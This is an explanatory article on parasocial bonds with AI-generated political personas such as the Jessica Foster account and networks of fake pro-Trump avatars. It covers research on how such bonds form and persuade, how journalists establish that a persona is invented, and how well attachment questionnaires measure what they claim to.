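# Parasocial attachment to synthetic political personas and its power to persuade

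## What synthetic political personas and parasocial bonds are

A synthetic political persona is an invented person, with an AI-generated face, voice or text, who posts political content as a character with a life and opinions. Like any influencer's account, the persona's account posts selfies, jokes and complaints about the weather, with an occasional remark about immigration or a candidate. The Jessica Foster account is a well-known example. People who follow such an account for long enough may come to feel that they know the character, a one-sided feeling that communication researchers call parasocial. Cambridge Dictionary chose "parasocial" as its word of the year for 2025. Its definition, which appears in the University of Cambridge's *Why people form parasocial relationships* (2025), covers a connection that someone feels with a famous stranger, a fictional character or an artificial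 intelligence.

Synthetic political personas are a type of virtual influencer, a computer-made character with a social media following. The term covers political and non-political characters, whether or not their audiences are told they are artificial. *Parasocial interactions with real and virtual influencers* (Stein et al., 2022) describes virtual influencers as digitally rendered characters who present the same type of content as human influencers. Political personas are often not disclosed as artificial.

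### Deepfakes, chatbots and scripted humans

A deepfake of a politician attributes false words or acts to a real person. In explaining the term "AI slop", Fortune (2025) distinguishes using AI to turn existing images into a new video clip from using newer tools to make a picture from only a written prompt. A politician can deny a deepfake, and a reporter can check where the politician was that day. Nobody can issue a denial on behalf of a synthetic persona, because the deception is about whether the speaker exists. Every factual statement on the account might still be true. Both kinds of deception can occur together, as when a persona's operator publishes a picture of the character shaking hands with a real president, which misrepresents the president as well.

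A chatbot replies to what each user writes, whereas a persona's followers all see the same post. Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Companionship Develops*, apply parasocial theory to AI companions, which are chatbots that people use for friendship or romance. They identify the companions' ability to "talk back" as the key difference from older media figures. The distinction is less clear for influencers who answer comments. Möri (2024), in *Anytime, anywhere, and with a variety of media characters*, discusses this as the "interactivity problem", a term from the media psychologist Tilo Hartmann. Once a follower gets a personal answer, it is no longer clear that the exchange is one-sided. A persona whose operator lets a language model handle the replies is partly a chatbot, at least for the followers who write in. Findings about companions may apply to those followers and not to the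 (usually much larger) group who only scroll.

Whether an account is a synthetic persona depends on whether the person it presents exists, and who writes the words is secondary. A human creator who reads out an AI-written script is not a synthetic persona, because the face belongs to someone who has a past, can change his or her mind, and can suffer for a lie. An invented woman with a generated face is one even if a campaign worker types every line by hand. Some cases are less clear. A real man who alters his face with a filter and gives his own opinions is not invented, but an actor hired to perform a false biography from a generated script could reasonably be classified either way.

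### From Horton and Wohl to the modern distinction

The study of these feelings began in 1956, when the sociologists Donald Horton and R. Richard Wohl published an essay on radio and television performers in the journal *Psychiatry*. They drew on observation and ran no experiment, as AURA Lab's *Parasocial interaction* points out. They were struck that people in a mass audience responded to a performer as intimately as they would to a friend. Some viewers waited every evening for the newsreader's greeting so that they could return it. Horton and Wohl wrote that the new media "give the illusion of face-to-face relationship with the performer" (quoted in Kurtin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2018, *The Development of Parasocial Relationships on YouTube*). In the word "parasocial", "para" refers to the one-sidedness of the relationship and "social" to its intimacy.

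Horton and Wohl held that viewers feel a give-and-take with a newsreader while knowing that the newsreader cannot hear them. Möri also describes viewers who, when a television series ends, grieve for characters they always knew were fictional. So bonds with people who do not exist are not new, and they do not require deceit. With a synthetic political persona, however, the follower may not know that the character is invented, and the character comments on real elections. Whether not knowing affects the bond is an open question, but the older findings about fiction give some reason to expect that it matters less than one would suppose.

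Horton and Wohl's 1956 essay used "parasocial relationship" both for what happens during a broadcast and for the tie that develops over many, and later researchers often treated the two as one. Schramm, Liebers and colleagues (2024), in *Research trends on parasocial interactions and relationships with media characters*, count distinguishing them among the field's most important theoretical advances.

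Parasocial interaction is the feeling of being in contact with a media figure who does not know you, and it lasts only as long as a single exposure, such as one video clip. The viewer is aware of the figure, feels that the figure is aware of them, and adjusts their behavior as they would in conversation, for example by nodding. A performer can prompt this feeling by looking into the camera and saying "you".

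A parasocial relationship, also called an "attachment" or "bond" here, is a lasting one-sided connection that builds up over repeated exposures to a figure. It continues between exposures, so someone with a strong bond might wonder on the way to work what the figure would think of the morning's news. Parasocial interaction depends on how the figure addresses the viewer, while the bond depends more on how attractive or credible the figure seems and on the viewer's age, gender and habits of attachment.

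Parasocial interaction and parasocial bonds can each occur without the other. A stranger in an advertisement can create a sense of interaction by looking at you and greeting you, and a fan can be devoted to an actor who never faces the camera. Möri cites research in which interaction was not necessary for a bond to form, although it did increase viewers' sense that the tie ran both ways, which strengthened their feeling of friendship. An experiment that shows strangers one video can capture parasocial interaction and perhaps the start of a bond, but the worry about a persona with a loyal following concerns the bond itself, which takes weeks or months to form.

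### The four stages of a bond

The most detailed account of how a single encounter turns into attachment is Tukachinsky and Stever's *Theorizing development of parasocial engagement* (2018), which adapts a psychological model of how people form ordinary relationships. It describes the bond as a process with four stages that differ in kind, whereas earlier work had mostly treated it as one feeling that grows stronger or weaker. A table in *Supplemental Online Materials (Appendix A) for Theorizing Development of Parasocial Engagement* (2018) lists the viewer's goal, thoughts, feelings and behaviour at each stage.

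Suppose Ruth, a bus driver, comes across a short video by Cal, a dairy farmer, in which he mends a fence and grumbles about the price of diesel. In *initiation*, Ruth only wants to form an impression of him. Because she knows almost nothing about him, she pays attention, is curious, compares herself with him, and judges him critically. She may find him good-looking or competent, but she does not yet like him as a person. She intends to watch another of his videos if one turns up.

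In *experimentation* she wants to reduce that uncertainty. She looks for more of Cal's videos, learns that he took over the farm from an aunt, and begins to predict what he will say. Liking and sympathy appear at this point. Dislike can appear too, since the model allows for negative bonds. A person who follows an account to be annoyed by it is still involved with it.

*Intensification* is the stage at which Ruth seeks closeness. She feels that she knows Cal well. She thinks of him on her route, holds imaginary conversations with him, gets upset at his bad news, and talks about him with colleagues. Tukachinsky and Stever place following a figure on social media in this stage, which looks dated because many people do it in the first minute on a platform where following takes one tap. A follower count is therefore poor evidence of how far the bonds have developed.

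In *integration* Cal becomes part of who Ruth is. She calls herself a fan and others know her as one. She feels devoted to him, turns to his videos for comfort and resents people who mock him. She is also less critical of him in a scandal. In one questionnaire item that Tukachinsky and Stever assign to this stage, the fan agrees that any criminal accusation against the figure must be false. If the model is right, followers at different stages would react very differently to exposure after attachment (learning that a persona is artificial after following it for some time). Someone in experimentation might lose interest and stop following, while someone in integration might refuse to believe it or feel something like the loss of a friendship. Möri reports that people with stronger bonds are consistently more distressed when a bond breaks.

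No stage in the model requires Cal to exist, but that doesn't prove that people go through these stages with an invented farmer. Möri notes that the model still needs more testing, and few followers of any account are likely to get as far as Ruth did.

### Why attachment might persuade

Ruth now hears Cal say that the government should scrap a fuel tax. Researchers have several hypotheses about why she might move towards his view when she would have ignored a stranger's.

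The most obvious way a parasocial bond might persuade is through trust. The social psychologist Simone Schnall, quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's *Feel a Connection to a Celebrity You've Never Met*, says that people come to feel they know and can trust the figures they are attached to. Advertising research offers some support. *The Impact of Following Duration on the Perception of Influencers* (2025), an online study of 217 people, found that those who had followed an influencer for a moderate or long time rated the influencer as more credible when they saw sponsored posts than newer followers and non-followers did. They also reported more parasocial interaction, and both differences were associated with more effective advertising. But the study could not randomly assign how long people had followed an influencer. People who never warmed to the influencer had presumably stopped following by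 then, so the long-term followers may have been more trusting from the start. Persuading someone to buy a product is also a smaller change than persuading them to give up a political position.

Another proposal is that attachment lowers counter-arguing, the silent objections people raise when they notice someone trying to persuade them. Ruth does not watch Cal as she would a party broadcast, and the fuel tax comes up in the middle of a story about a sick calf. Tukachinsky and Stever list counter-arguing among the outcomes of a bond more than once, the later time alongside persuasion and reactance (the irritation people feel when they sense pressure), but they don't commit to a simple decline. An attached follower who feels used might push back harder than a stranger would.

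Perceived similarity could persuade people too. Ruth may take Cal's opinion as a guide because he seems to be her sort of person. Similarity also helps bonds form, with superficial likeness mattering at the start and deeper likeness later. If people both bond with and agree with figures who resemble them, attachment and agreement will go together even where attachment doesn't cause the agreement.

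Repeated contact may also matter, because someone attached to Cal sees a hundred of his posts where a passer-by sees one, and small effects may add up. Kurtin and colleagues asked 293 American undergraduates about their favourite YouTube personality, and found that students who used YouTube more had stronger bonds. The correlation was weak, at 0.27 (0 would mean no link, 1 a perfect one), and the study measured exposure to YouTube in general, not to the favourite. Repetition is also a rival explanation for persuasion, because a slogan seen a hundred times might become persuasive with no character attached to it.

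Most research on parasocial bonds cannot separate influence from prior agreement. Of the 281 studies from 2016 to 2020 that Schramm and colleagues reviewed, 59.1% were surveys and 24.6% were experiments. The samples were mostly young and female, and 97.5% of the studies looked at friendly bonds. Breves, Liebers and colleagues (2025) also write in *Beyond likes* that existing studies emphasise how friendly bonds influence audiences. People who follow a political account because they detest it are therefore nearly absent from the literature.

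### Three separate questions

Judging a persona means asking whether followers form a bond with it, whether that bond changes their political views, and whether disclosure (any way of telling the audience that the persona is artificial) weakens either the bond or the change in views. These questions need separate answers. Followers can adore a character without changing how they vote, and a persona can shift opinions among people who feel nothing for it if its arguments are good or repeated often. Disclosure might make the character seem colder while leaving its arguments as convincing as before, or reduce trust in it without reducing affection. A study that measures only warmth towards a character can't show whether that character changes votes.

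The evidence on all three relies on a few statistical ideas.

In a randomised experiment, researchers assign participants to groups at random. Half might watch Cal's videos that discuss the fuel tax, and half the same videos with that part removed, before both groups answer questions about the tax. Because the assignment is random, the groups are alike on average in everything else, including traits nobody measured, so a later difference larger than chance would produce comes from the videos. If a survey finds that Cal's followers dislike the fuel tax more than other people do, researchers can't tell from it whether he convinced them or they followed him because they already disliked the tax.

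Preregistration means that researchers publish a dated plan before they see the data, stating their hypotheses, measures and analysis. This guards against reporting only the results that came out positive by chance. By the usual standard, a test of something that has no effect still has a 5% chance of giving a positive result. With twenty unrelated tests of this kind, the chance of at least one false positive is about 64%. Readers can check the plan to see whether the reported result was the one the researchers set out to test.

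A standard deviation (SD) measures how widely a group's answers vary around their average. In Kurtin and colleagues' survey, the students' average bond with their favourite was 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 5, with an SD of 0.61. If the scores followed a bell curve, about two thirds of the students fell between 2.61 and 3.83. Researchers use the SD to compare effects across studies that measure opinions on different scales, such as five-point and hundred-point ones. An effect of 0.2 SD on the students' scale would be a shift of about 0.12 points, which would move the average person from the middle of the group to roughly the 58th percentile. That is a small change for any one person but could matter across a large electorate.

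A confidence interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with a study's data, usually at the 95% level. Its width depends mainly on the number of participants. If an experiment with 200 people in each of two groups finds an effect of 0.10 SD, the interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.30, so the true effect could be zero, slightly negative, or three times the estimate. With 2,000 people in each group, the same estimate has an interval of about 0.04 to 0.16. A small study whose interval includes zero may have had too few participants to detect an effect, so it does not show that a persona fails to persuade.

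## Establishing whether a persona is fake and who follows it

Reporters can often establish that the person shown on a political account is invented. It is much harder to find out how many of the account's followers are real people who pay attention to it, because the public numbers count bots, curious onlookers and admirers together.

### The Jessica Foster account

Foster's account appeared on Instagram at the end of 2025. It presented a blonde, blue-eyed American soldier devoted to Donald Trump and carried no AI label. The Washington Post counted more than 50 photos and videos in about four months, in an investigation that The Philadelphia Inquirer also ran as *Thousands have swooned over this MAGA dream girl. She's made with AI*. In them, Foster stands beside an F-22 fighter jet, walks across a tarmac with Trump on the first day of the American strikes on Iran, meets Volodymyr Zelensky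 and Vladimir Putin, and holds the captured Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. In other posts she jokes, has pillow fights with other women soldiers and shows her feet.

The account linked to a page on OnlyFans, a subscription site popular with makers of pornography. The operator sold foot-fetish photographs there, and subscribers left tips that could exceed $100 on a single post, according to Diaz (2026), in *The most popular MAGA influencer you've never heard of*.

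Several details undermined her claimed army career. Veterans and users of Free Republic, a conservative forum, noticed that the name tape on her combat uniform read "JESSICA", where the army puts a surname. She wore the insignia of both a staff sergeant and a one-star general. One photo showed her addressing a "Border of Peace Conference", a garbled version of Trump's Board of Peace. An army spokeswoman told the Post that officials could find no record of her.

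Spanish sports outlets had already covered her because the operator had posted fake pictures of her with the footballer Lionel Messi at a White House reception. Diaz came across her in that coverage and published on 11 March 2026, and the Post followed later that month. OnlyFans removed the linked page, and the operator moved to Fanvue, a smaller competitor that allows labelled AI models. Instagram then took down her account for breaking its policies, which Meta confirmed to reporters, according to Politis' *AI-Generated 'MAGA Soldier' Gains 1 Million Followers Before Being Exposed*. The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that other accounts soon appeared with the same images. Nobody has publicly identified the operator.

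Journalists disagree about when the account started. The Post dates the first video to Thanksgiving, 27 November 2025, while Diaz writes that the profile went live on 14 December. One date is wrong or refers to something else, such as a relaunch. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1422* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of harms involving AI, uses the November date, but only because its editors date an incident from the earliest reported harm. November is better supported, because the Post describes the video and its caption, and The Daily Beast also reports that the account was posting that month. On either date, the account took roughly three months to reach a million followers, or around 10,000 new followers a day.

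Diaz and the Post report more than a million followers, while the news agency AFP, in The Star's *Fervent and fake*, reports nearly a million before the suspension. Rounding and different counting dates could easily explain the difference.

The conflicting accounts of the OnlyFans page are harder to reconcile. *The Instagram AI influencer grift is evolving* (Silverman and Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson said the page belonged to a creator whose identity OnlyFans had verified. When Silverman subscribed, he found pictures that appeared to show a real woman with her face hidden. A week later the company told the Post that it had removed the page for breaking its rules, which require verified human creators. A real woman may have passed the identity check, and the company may have later decided that selling under an invented face broke the rules. If so, the Foster character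 combined a generated face with a real woman's body, at least on the paid page.

### Hundreds of smaller accounts

Foster was one character with one very large account. Silverman and Mantzarlis counted ten accounts, including hers, that used fake celebrity photos to lead followers to paid adult pages, with nearly 3 million followers between them. On TikTok, The New York Times found that operators had spread similar characters over hundreds of smaller accounts. Its reporters began tracking AI-generated pro-Trump posts in January 2026 and found at least 304 accounts sharing them. Their article, which also ran in The Star as *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media*, reports that Purdue University's Governance and Responsible AI Lab (GRAIL) found another dozen accounts across TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. An analyst at Alethea, a company that sells detection of online threats,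 found nine more on YouTube. The total of about 325 is a minimum because it includes only the accounts these searches found.

Many of the accounts clearly had a common source. A blonde at a racetrack, a brunette at a stadium and a redhead at a basketball court all told the viewer that a Trump supporter had just made a friend, under the same ungrammatical caption. At least 13 accounts had the same biography text. The same characters, including a woman in a purple top in a wheelchair, appeared under several account names, and some of the accounts followed one another. Most of the accounts listed an American state as home but posted in stilted English.

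The characters were not consistent either. Reporters followed one account from early February, when it showed a brown-eyed brunette in a car. Over the next 37 videos her appearance changed six times, and she became blonde and blue-eyed along the way. Another character, a platinum blonde whose video Trump himself reposted, spoke with a heavy foreign accent on 15 January and an American one the next day. This matters for attachment because followers can get to know little about a character who keeps changing. Foster, who looked the same in every picture and had a running story, was a better candidate for attachment.

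Several accounts had more than 35,000 followers, Trump's platinum blonde had more than 51,000, and some posts passed 500,000 views. None of the accounts the Times reviewed identified its character as AI-generated. Zuhair Lakhani, a co-founder of Doublespeed, estimated that each post probably cost $1 to $3 to make. His company sells synthetic influencers to advertisers, so he has an interest in making them sound cheap. At that price, the 37 videos on the changing account cost $37 to $111 in total. Either a student or a government could pay that, so the cost is very weak evidence of who is behind an account.

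Neither the Times nor the researchers it consulted found a similar left-leaning network. The absence may be real, or it may partly reflect the search, because the Times set out to track pro-Trump posts. AFP mentions anti-Trump AI accounts, but its example is a Facebook page that shows the president riding a tricycle through rubbish, which is satire with no invented supporter. One operator tried both sides. The KQED podcast episode *The Emily Hart Saga, Part 1* features an interview with a 22-year-old medical student in India, called "Sam" in the programme, who ran a fake pro-Trump nurse named Emily Hart. His liberal character, with dyed red hair and a nose ring, flopped, and viewers dismissed her as AI slop. Sam puts this down to conservatives being more gullible. But the Wired reporter Ej Dickson, who investigated him, thought the liberal character was less fully worked out, so the comparison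 was not fair.

### Cases outside the United States

In late February 2026, as the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, TikTok users began seeing videos of women in flight suits and Iranian uniforms who stood in front of fighter jets and said "Habibi, come to Iran". Women in Iran may not serve in combat roles. The videos drew more than 25 million views within days, according to Alethea's *A Network of Inauthentic Accounts Promoting Iranian Military Strength*. Alethea found that most of the accounts dated from around February, carried identical captions and had posted almost nothing else. Many had nearly the same user name. These characters had no biography or ongoing story, so they barely count as personas and gave viewers little to become attached to.

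Japan's lower house election that month produced something closer to a recurring cast. A YouTube channel of AI-generated grandmothers ranting about politics collected nearly six million views, according to The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation*. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Political Videos Spread During Japanese Election* (2026) records that other users circulated invented street interviews in which passers-by backed a candidate. A passer-by in such a clip appears only once, and the clip might persuade without any parasocial bond, by suggesting that ordinary people agree.

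### Checking whether the person exists

The most reliable check is to look for traces that a real life would leave outside the account. Foster claimed to have a job, but the employer had no record of her. She also claimed to have attended heavily photographed events but appeared in none of the coverage. A persona who says she is a mother of three in Ohio is harder to disprove because there is no list to check her against. An implausible biography is weaker evidence. Dickson grew suspicious of Emily Hart partly because a loudly conservative young woman seemed unlikely to choose New York City for college and stay, though she granted that such women exist.

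Visible errors can reveal that a persona is fake. Tuquero (2026), in *Social media clips of crying U.S. soldiers may be AI-generated*, examined 11 accounts that mostly posted AI-made service members in tears. One uniform had a gibberish name and three full stops in "U.S.", and others had the rank patch in the wrong place. Some clips had the watermark of the software that made them. But an operator can crop out a watermark, and image generators make fewer mistakes every year, so the absence of these signs does not show that the person is real.

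Software can also label authentic material as fake, so its verdicts need caution. During the Japanese campaign, the chatbot Grok declared a candidate's authentic video of a large rally to be AI-generated. Silverman and Mantzarlis describe a self-styled research institute that ran forensic tools on screenshots of an Instagram post and accused the New York Times of publishing a fabricated photograph of a crowd in Tehran. The accusation got more than 600,000 views before the institute deleted it. Screenshots lose most of the information that such tools need.

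Repeated captions and scripts show that accounts share a supplier, but they are weak evidence that the speaker is invented. Tani (2026), in *Paid actors, AI writing*, reported on businesses that pay real people to perform nearly identical videos attacking Democrats, which reach millions of viewers. The same face under several names is better evidence, although a hired actor could also appear under several names. A face that changes from video to video on a single account, as on the account the Times followed, is close to conclusive.

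Sometimes the person shown is real but has nothing to do with the account. In *Stolen Faces*, Steel (2026) documented at least 293 TikTok and Instagram accounts that used deepfakes of real influencers, some of them Canadian, to inflame Canadians about the trade war with the United States. The deepfakes gave the influencers AI voices and redrawn lips. The accounts had posted 3,201 videos since August, with 22.1 million views. The influencers can deny having said the words, so an analyst who traces a face to a real person should ask that person about the account before concluding that it is genuine.

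### Who earns from it and who runs it

A reporter can start from a persona's profile and trace how it makes money. Foster's profile led to foot photographs. AFP found a pro-Trump character's profile that linked to a shop selling political artwork for up to $500. Among Tuquero's accounts, a page called "Brave Marine", with 31,000 followers, linked to a site listing maritime jobs, and the phone number on the site's registration had earlier appeared in fraud campaigns. Many of the other accounts weren't selling anything. They may still earn platform payments for views, or their operators may be building an audience before adding a link.

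Emily Hart's operator, Sam, is the only one here who has explained his motives. He says he wanted money for travel and a possible move to America, had no sympathy for the politics, and made a few thousand dollars within days of opening a Fanvue page. His account is plausible but self-reported. People who run personas for a government do not give podcast interviews, so the known cases probably over-represent operators motivated by money.

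TikTok reached a similar conclusion about the 304 accounts. After a review, it reported "zero indication of covert influence operations", called the operators spammers seeking engagement, and said it was removing the accounts. TikTok can see logins and devices that outsiders can't, so its conclusion carries more weight than a guess from captions. But it published none of that evidence, and finding spam is more comfortable for a platform than finding foreign interference.

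Researchers differ on the purpose of the accounts. Daniel Schiff, a co-director of GRAIL, told AFP that many such accounts use politics "as a means rather than an end", which fits TikTok's view. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, the lab's other co-director, suggested that the small changes to the characters might be attempts to reach particular audiences, though a seller testing which face gets the most clicks would make the same changes. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit that teaches the public about AI, thought the volume was meant to create an illusion of majority opinion. Joan Donovan, who studies media manipulation at Boston University, worried that someone could later use accounts built for profit to spread propaganda. The Republican National Committee denied any part in the accounts. Lakhani said that Doublespeed had declined requests for political work from Democrats, Republicans and foreign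 parties, but that other companies were accepting such contracts.

The Iranian videos split opinion in the same way. Alethea judged them an apparent information operation and thought they might belong to a wider Iranian effort, but it left the attribution open because the accounts provided too little evidence. TikTok removed 52 accounts and said they did not appear to be part of a covert operation, suggesting that some users were taking advantage of a viral trend, according to NDTV's *Are Iranian Women In Combat Against US, Israel?*. ThePrint reported that new clips kept appearing after the removals. Alethea has good evidence for a common operator, since dozens of people copying a trend would not all open accounts with variations on "Fatimah" in the same month. Its evidence that a state was behind them is mostly their timing, but such videos also get the most views during a war. Alethea has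 a commercial interest in finding such campaigns because it sells the software that it credits with catching them.

Operators seeking money use the same tools and leave the same public traces as those promoting a cause, so an outside analyst can often identify a single operator but not the motive. Researchers seem able to learn more about who is responsible when they can study a large network for months. Steel concluded that the Canadian network was almost certainly run from outside North America. Even then, the result is usually a location or a likelihood. MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026) describes videos smearing two Democratic Senate candidates only as "believed to be linked to Russia".

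A commercial motive does not make the politics harmless, either. The follower hears the same sentence about immigration whatever the operator wanted from it.

### What follower counts, likes and comments show

Diaz quotes a commentator, Ara Rubyan, who was struck by "how badly a million people needed her to be real". The public numbers don't support that claim.

Some views, likes and followers don't come from people. Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of fake videos about celebrities and Democratic candidates before the 2026 midterms, according to the Bloomberg investigation summarised in Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026). Alethea found Iranian accounts with no followers and millions of likes, and others that gained hundreds of thousands of followers within days of opening. Patterns like these are a useful warning sign, but their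 absence is weaker evidence that an account is genuine, because a careful operator can buy followers and likes in believable proportions.

Views mostly measure how often a platform put a video in front of someone. Tuquero's 11 accounts had about 174,000 followers and 29.6 million views, or 170 views per follower. Followers can have produced only a fraction of those views, so most viewers probably didn't follow the accounts. Emily Hart had about 15,000 followers and, by Sam's count, 20 million views. Some of her clips invited viewers to replay them several times, so fewer people watched than the view count suggests.

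A like is a little more informative because somebody has to tap the screen, but it may mean only that a man finds the picture attractive. Some of Foster's photos passed 30,000 likes, which is 3% of a million followers. People also followed her for different reasons. Many were evidently drawn mainly by sexual interest, while others probably came out of curiosity after the Spanish coverage, or to laugh. The same person may follow several of these characters, so combined totals, such as the nearly 3 million followers for ten accounts, count some people more than once.

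Comments are the most informative evidence. Foster's posts drew more than 100,000 of them. The Post found that some commenters called her out as AI, while many praised her looks, posted heart-eyed emojis or cheered her on. Most of these are things people would say to a stranger. One user, however, asked, "Why do you NEVER reply?" That person had written more than once and expected an answer, which looks like the start of a one-sided relationship. Commenters on Tuquero's soldier videos seemed not to notice even the AI labels that some clips carried, but this doesn't show that they felt affection for the soldiers. People can also feel affection for a persona they know is artificial. The investor Olivia Moore spent $100 on an invented student who joined the TikTok craze around sorority recruitment at the University of Alabama. Thousands of viewers could not tell that she was artificial, and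 some fans did not mind, according to *An AI-generated influencer entered Alabama 'RushTok'* (Watson, 2026).

The clearest signs of attachment in any of these cases were in private messages, which the public can't see. Paying subscribers asked Emily Hart whether she was real or AI, then went on telling her about their loneliness, their bad marriages and the deaths of people they loved. Sam says he told paying subscribers that she was artificial, and that two or three replied that they had guessed and would support her anyway because she supported Trump. In Tukachinsky and Stever's model, people who confide like this have reached intensification, the stage of seeking closeness. But paying subscribers were a small minority of her followers, and the reports of their messages come from Sam and the journalists who interviewed him.

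### From a million followers to the attached ones

A rough calculation shows how few of a persona's followers might feel they know her. For an account with a million followers, about the size of Foster's, it assumes that 80% of the followers are people, 25% of those people regularly see the posts, 20% of the regular viewers like the character herself rather than following only for the pictures, the novelty or the joke, and 25% of those who like her feel they know her. No study has measured these shares for a political persona, so the table also gives a low and a high guess for each.

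| Step | Low guess | Middle guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Are people | 60%: 600,000 | 80%: 800,000 | 95%: 950,000 |
| Regularly see the posts | 10%: 60,000 | 25%: 200,000 | 40%: 380,000 |
| Like the character herself | 10%: 6,000 | 20%: 40,000 | 40%: 152,000 |
| Feel they know her | 10%: 600 | 25%: 10,000 | 50%: 76,000 |

The middle column ends at 10,000 people, or 1% of the follower count. The outer columns end at 600 and 76,000, more than a hundred times apart, though no single guess looks absurd. Errors multiply across the steps, so any confident estimate of the number of attached followers, high or low, is suspect.

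Foster's public numbers narrow this only slightly. If her best photos got 30,000 likes, all from followers, the low column would mean that half of all regular viewers liked the same picture, which seems too many. But some likes probably came from bots or from people who had never followed her. Her 100,000 comments could have come from 100,000 people writing once or from 10,000 writing ten times each, and only the second group would look much like devoted followers. An analyst with access to the comments can count distinct authors and see how many came back over several months. Instagram could replace the first two guesses with figures from its own records, but somebody would have to ask the followers about the last two.

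## Measuring a follower's attachment

Researchers use questionnaires to measure how followers feel about a media figure. A respondent reads a list of statements about the figure and rates their agreement with each, usually from 1 to 5. The average rating is the respondent's score. Researchers call each statement an item and the whole set a scale.

A scale is reliable if its items produce consistent answers, and valid if it measures what researchers use it to measure. Most parasocial scales are reliable, but their validity is weaker, especially when the figure doesn't exist.

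### The main scales

| Scale | Items | Tested on | What it captures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasocial Interaction Scale (1985) | 20, or 10 in the short form | Viewers of local television news | A friendly bond, mixed with liking |
| PSI Process Scales (2008) | 112 | Full structure never validated | Reactions while watching |
| Experience of Parasocial Interaction scale, or EPSI (2011) | 6 | People who had just watched a short clip | The feeling of being in contact |
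| Multiple parasocial relationships scale (2010) | 13 on friendship, others on romance | Later studies used it for film and series characters | Friendly and romantic bonds, separately |
| PRISM (2022) | 22 | 602 followers of online celebrities | A bond with an online celebrity |

Alan Rubin, Elizabeth Perse and Robert Powell wrote the Parasocial Interaction Scale for a study of loneliness and local news. Respondents say, for example, whether watching the figure feels like being with a friend. Although the scale's name refers to interaction, Rubin, Palmgreen and Sypher, in *Parasocial Interaction Scale*, define what it measures as a relationship of friendship or intimacy with a media figure. It is still the most common choice, used in 86 of the 281 studies that Schramm and colleagues reviewed. The next most common, the PSI Process Scales, appeared in 21.

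In one item of the long version, viewers agree that a newscaster's feelings about a story help them make up their own minds. This suits a study of news audiences, but in a study of a political persona it would count being persuaded as a sign of attachment. A researcher who then reported that attached followers are easier to persuade would partly be correlating persuasion with itself.

Holger Schramm and Tilo Hartmann designed the PSI Process Scales to measure what viewers think, feel and do while a figure is on screen. Few respondents would complete all 112 items, so researchers pick the ones that suit their study. Stein et al. used 15 in their experiment with a virtual influencer: six on attention and thought, five on feelings and four on behaviour. Another team would probably pick different items, which makes results hard to compare.

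Möri, Mangold and Fahr (2026), in *Enriching research of parasocial experiences through better measurement of parasocial processing (PSP)*, cut the list to nine items. They ran three preregistered surveys of 500 Americans each. Respondents recalled a film or series character they liked, disliked or felt indifferent to. The researchers assigned one of these three options at random, because people who choose freely tend to pick a favourite. The items fell into three groups, covering thoughts, feelings and outward reactions such as gestures. The last group was unreliable at first, perhaps partly because some respondents took "out loud" to mean shouting, and it worked better after the team reworded two of its items.

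The three groups of items need separate scores when the figure may be fake. Someone who suspects that a soldier on Instagram is AI-generated will watch her closely and think hard about what she does. That person would score high on the thinking items without being attached to her.

The EPSI scale, by Tilo Hartmann and Charlotte Goldhoorn, is much narrower. Its items cover only whether the viewer felt that the figure was aware of them, knew they were paying attention and responded to them. The scores change with what happens on screen. Rosaen, Dibble and Hartmann (2019), in *Does the Experience of Parasocial Interaction Enhance Persuasiveness of Video Public Service Messages?*, showed 465 people short health videos and found that EPSI scores depended on whether the speaker's body was turned towards the viewer.

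Riva Tukachinsky's scale separates friendship from romantic love. Its friendship items cover trust and support, such as whether the respondent could confide in the figure or count on them in hard times. The romantic items would be useful for an account like Jessica Foster's, where many followers came for her looks. But researchers seldom study romantic feelings, which only 11 of the 281 studies reviewed by Schramm and colleagues dealt with. The Parasocial Interaction Scale has a single item on attractiveness, which has little effect on the average score.

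PRISM, short for Parasocial Relationships in Social Media, is the only one of the five designed for online figures. Boyd, Morrow and Rocconi (2022), in *Development and Validation of the Parasocial Relationship in Social Media Survey*, revised 36 items from older scales and kept the 22 that fell cleanly into four parts: interest, knowledge, identification and interaction. They recruited respondents from 44 countries, mostly through links on social media and university mailings. The average age was just under 24, and nearly three quarters mainly used YouTube to follow their celebrity. Boyd, Rocconi and Morrow (2024), in *Construct validation and measurement invariance of the Parasocial Relationships in Social Media*, found the same four parts. According to the *PRISM Survey FAQ*, anyone may use the scale if they cite it. At least one other scale, presented in *Where you lead, I will follow*,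 measures parasocial involvement with influencers.

PRISM has the same problem as the old newscaster item, on a larger scale. Most of its six identification items concern sharing the celebrity's beliefs, opinions or choices. That is a reasonable sign of closeness to a gaming streamer, but when a persona posts about immigration, a committed voter who agrees with every post gets a high identification score on the first day. Researchers who study political influence should leave these six items out of the attachment score and report them separately.

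### Scales that measure something other than their name

In 2016 Jayson Dibble, Tilo Hartmann and Sarah Rosaen argued in *Human Communication Research* that most of the field's scales had never been adequately tested for whether they captured the intended concept. Their main example was the Parasocial Interaction Scale, which researchers were using to measure liking or a lasting relationship while reporting the result as interaction. In an earlier study, *Parasocial Interaction as More Than Friendship* (2011), 249 people thought of a television figure they liked or disliked and then completed two measures of parasocial interaction, which did not seem to measure the same thing.

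In Möri and colleagues' second survey, 500 respondents filled in the nine new items and several older scales, and the researchers correlated the results.

| Scale | Thoughts | Feelings | Outward reactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasocial Interaction Scale (short form) | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.32 |
| Tukachinsky's friendship items | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.29 |
| EPSI | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The first two rows are almost the same, although one scale has "interaction" in its name and the other measures friendship. The third row looks quite different. The same pattern appeared in the third survey, so it is probably not due to chance. Still, all the respondents were recalling characters from films and series, and the gap might be smaller for influencers who talk straight into the camera.

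An older study's items, and how long people had known the figure, are therefore a better guide to what it measured than its title. Schramm and colleagues classified their 281 studies this way. If a paper was presented as a study of interaction but had measured a relationship, they counted it as a study of relationships.

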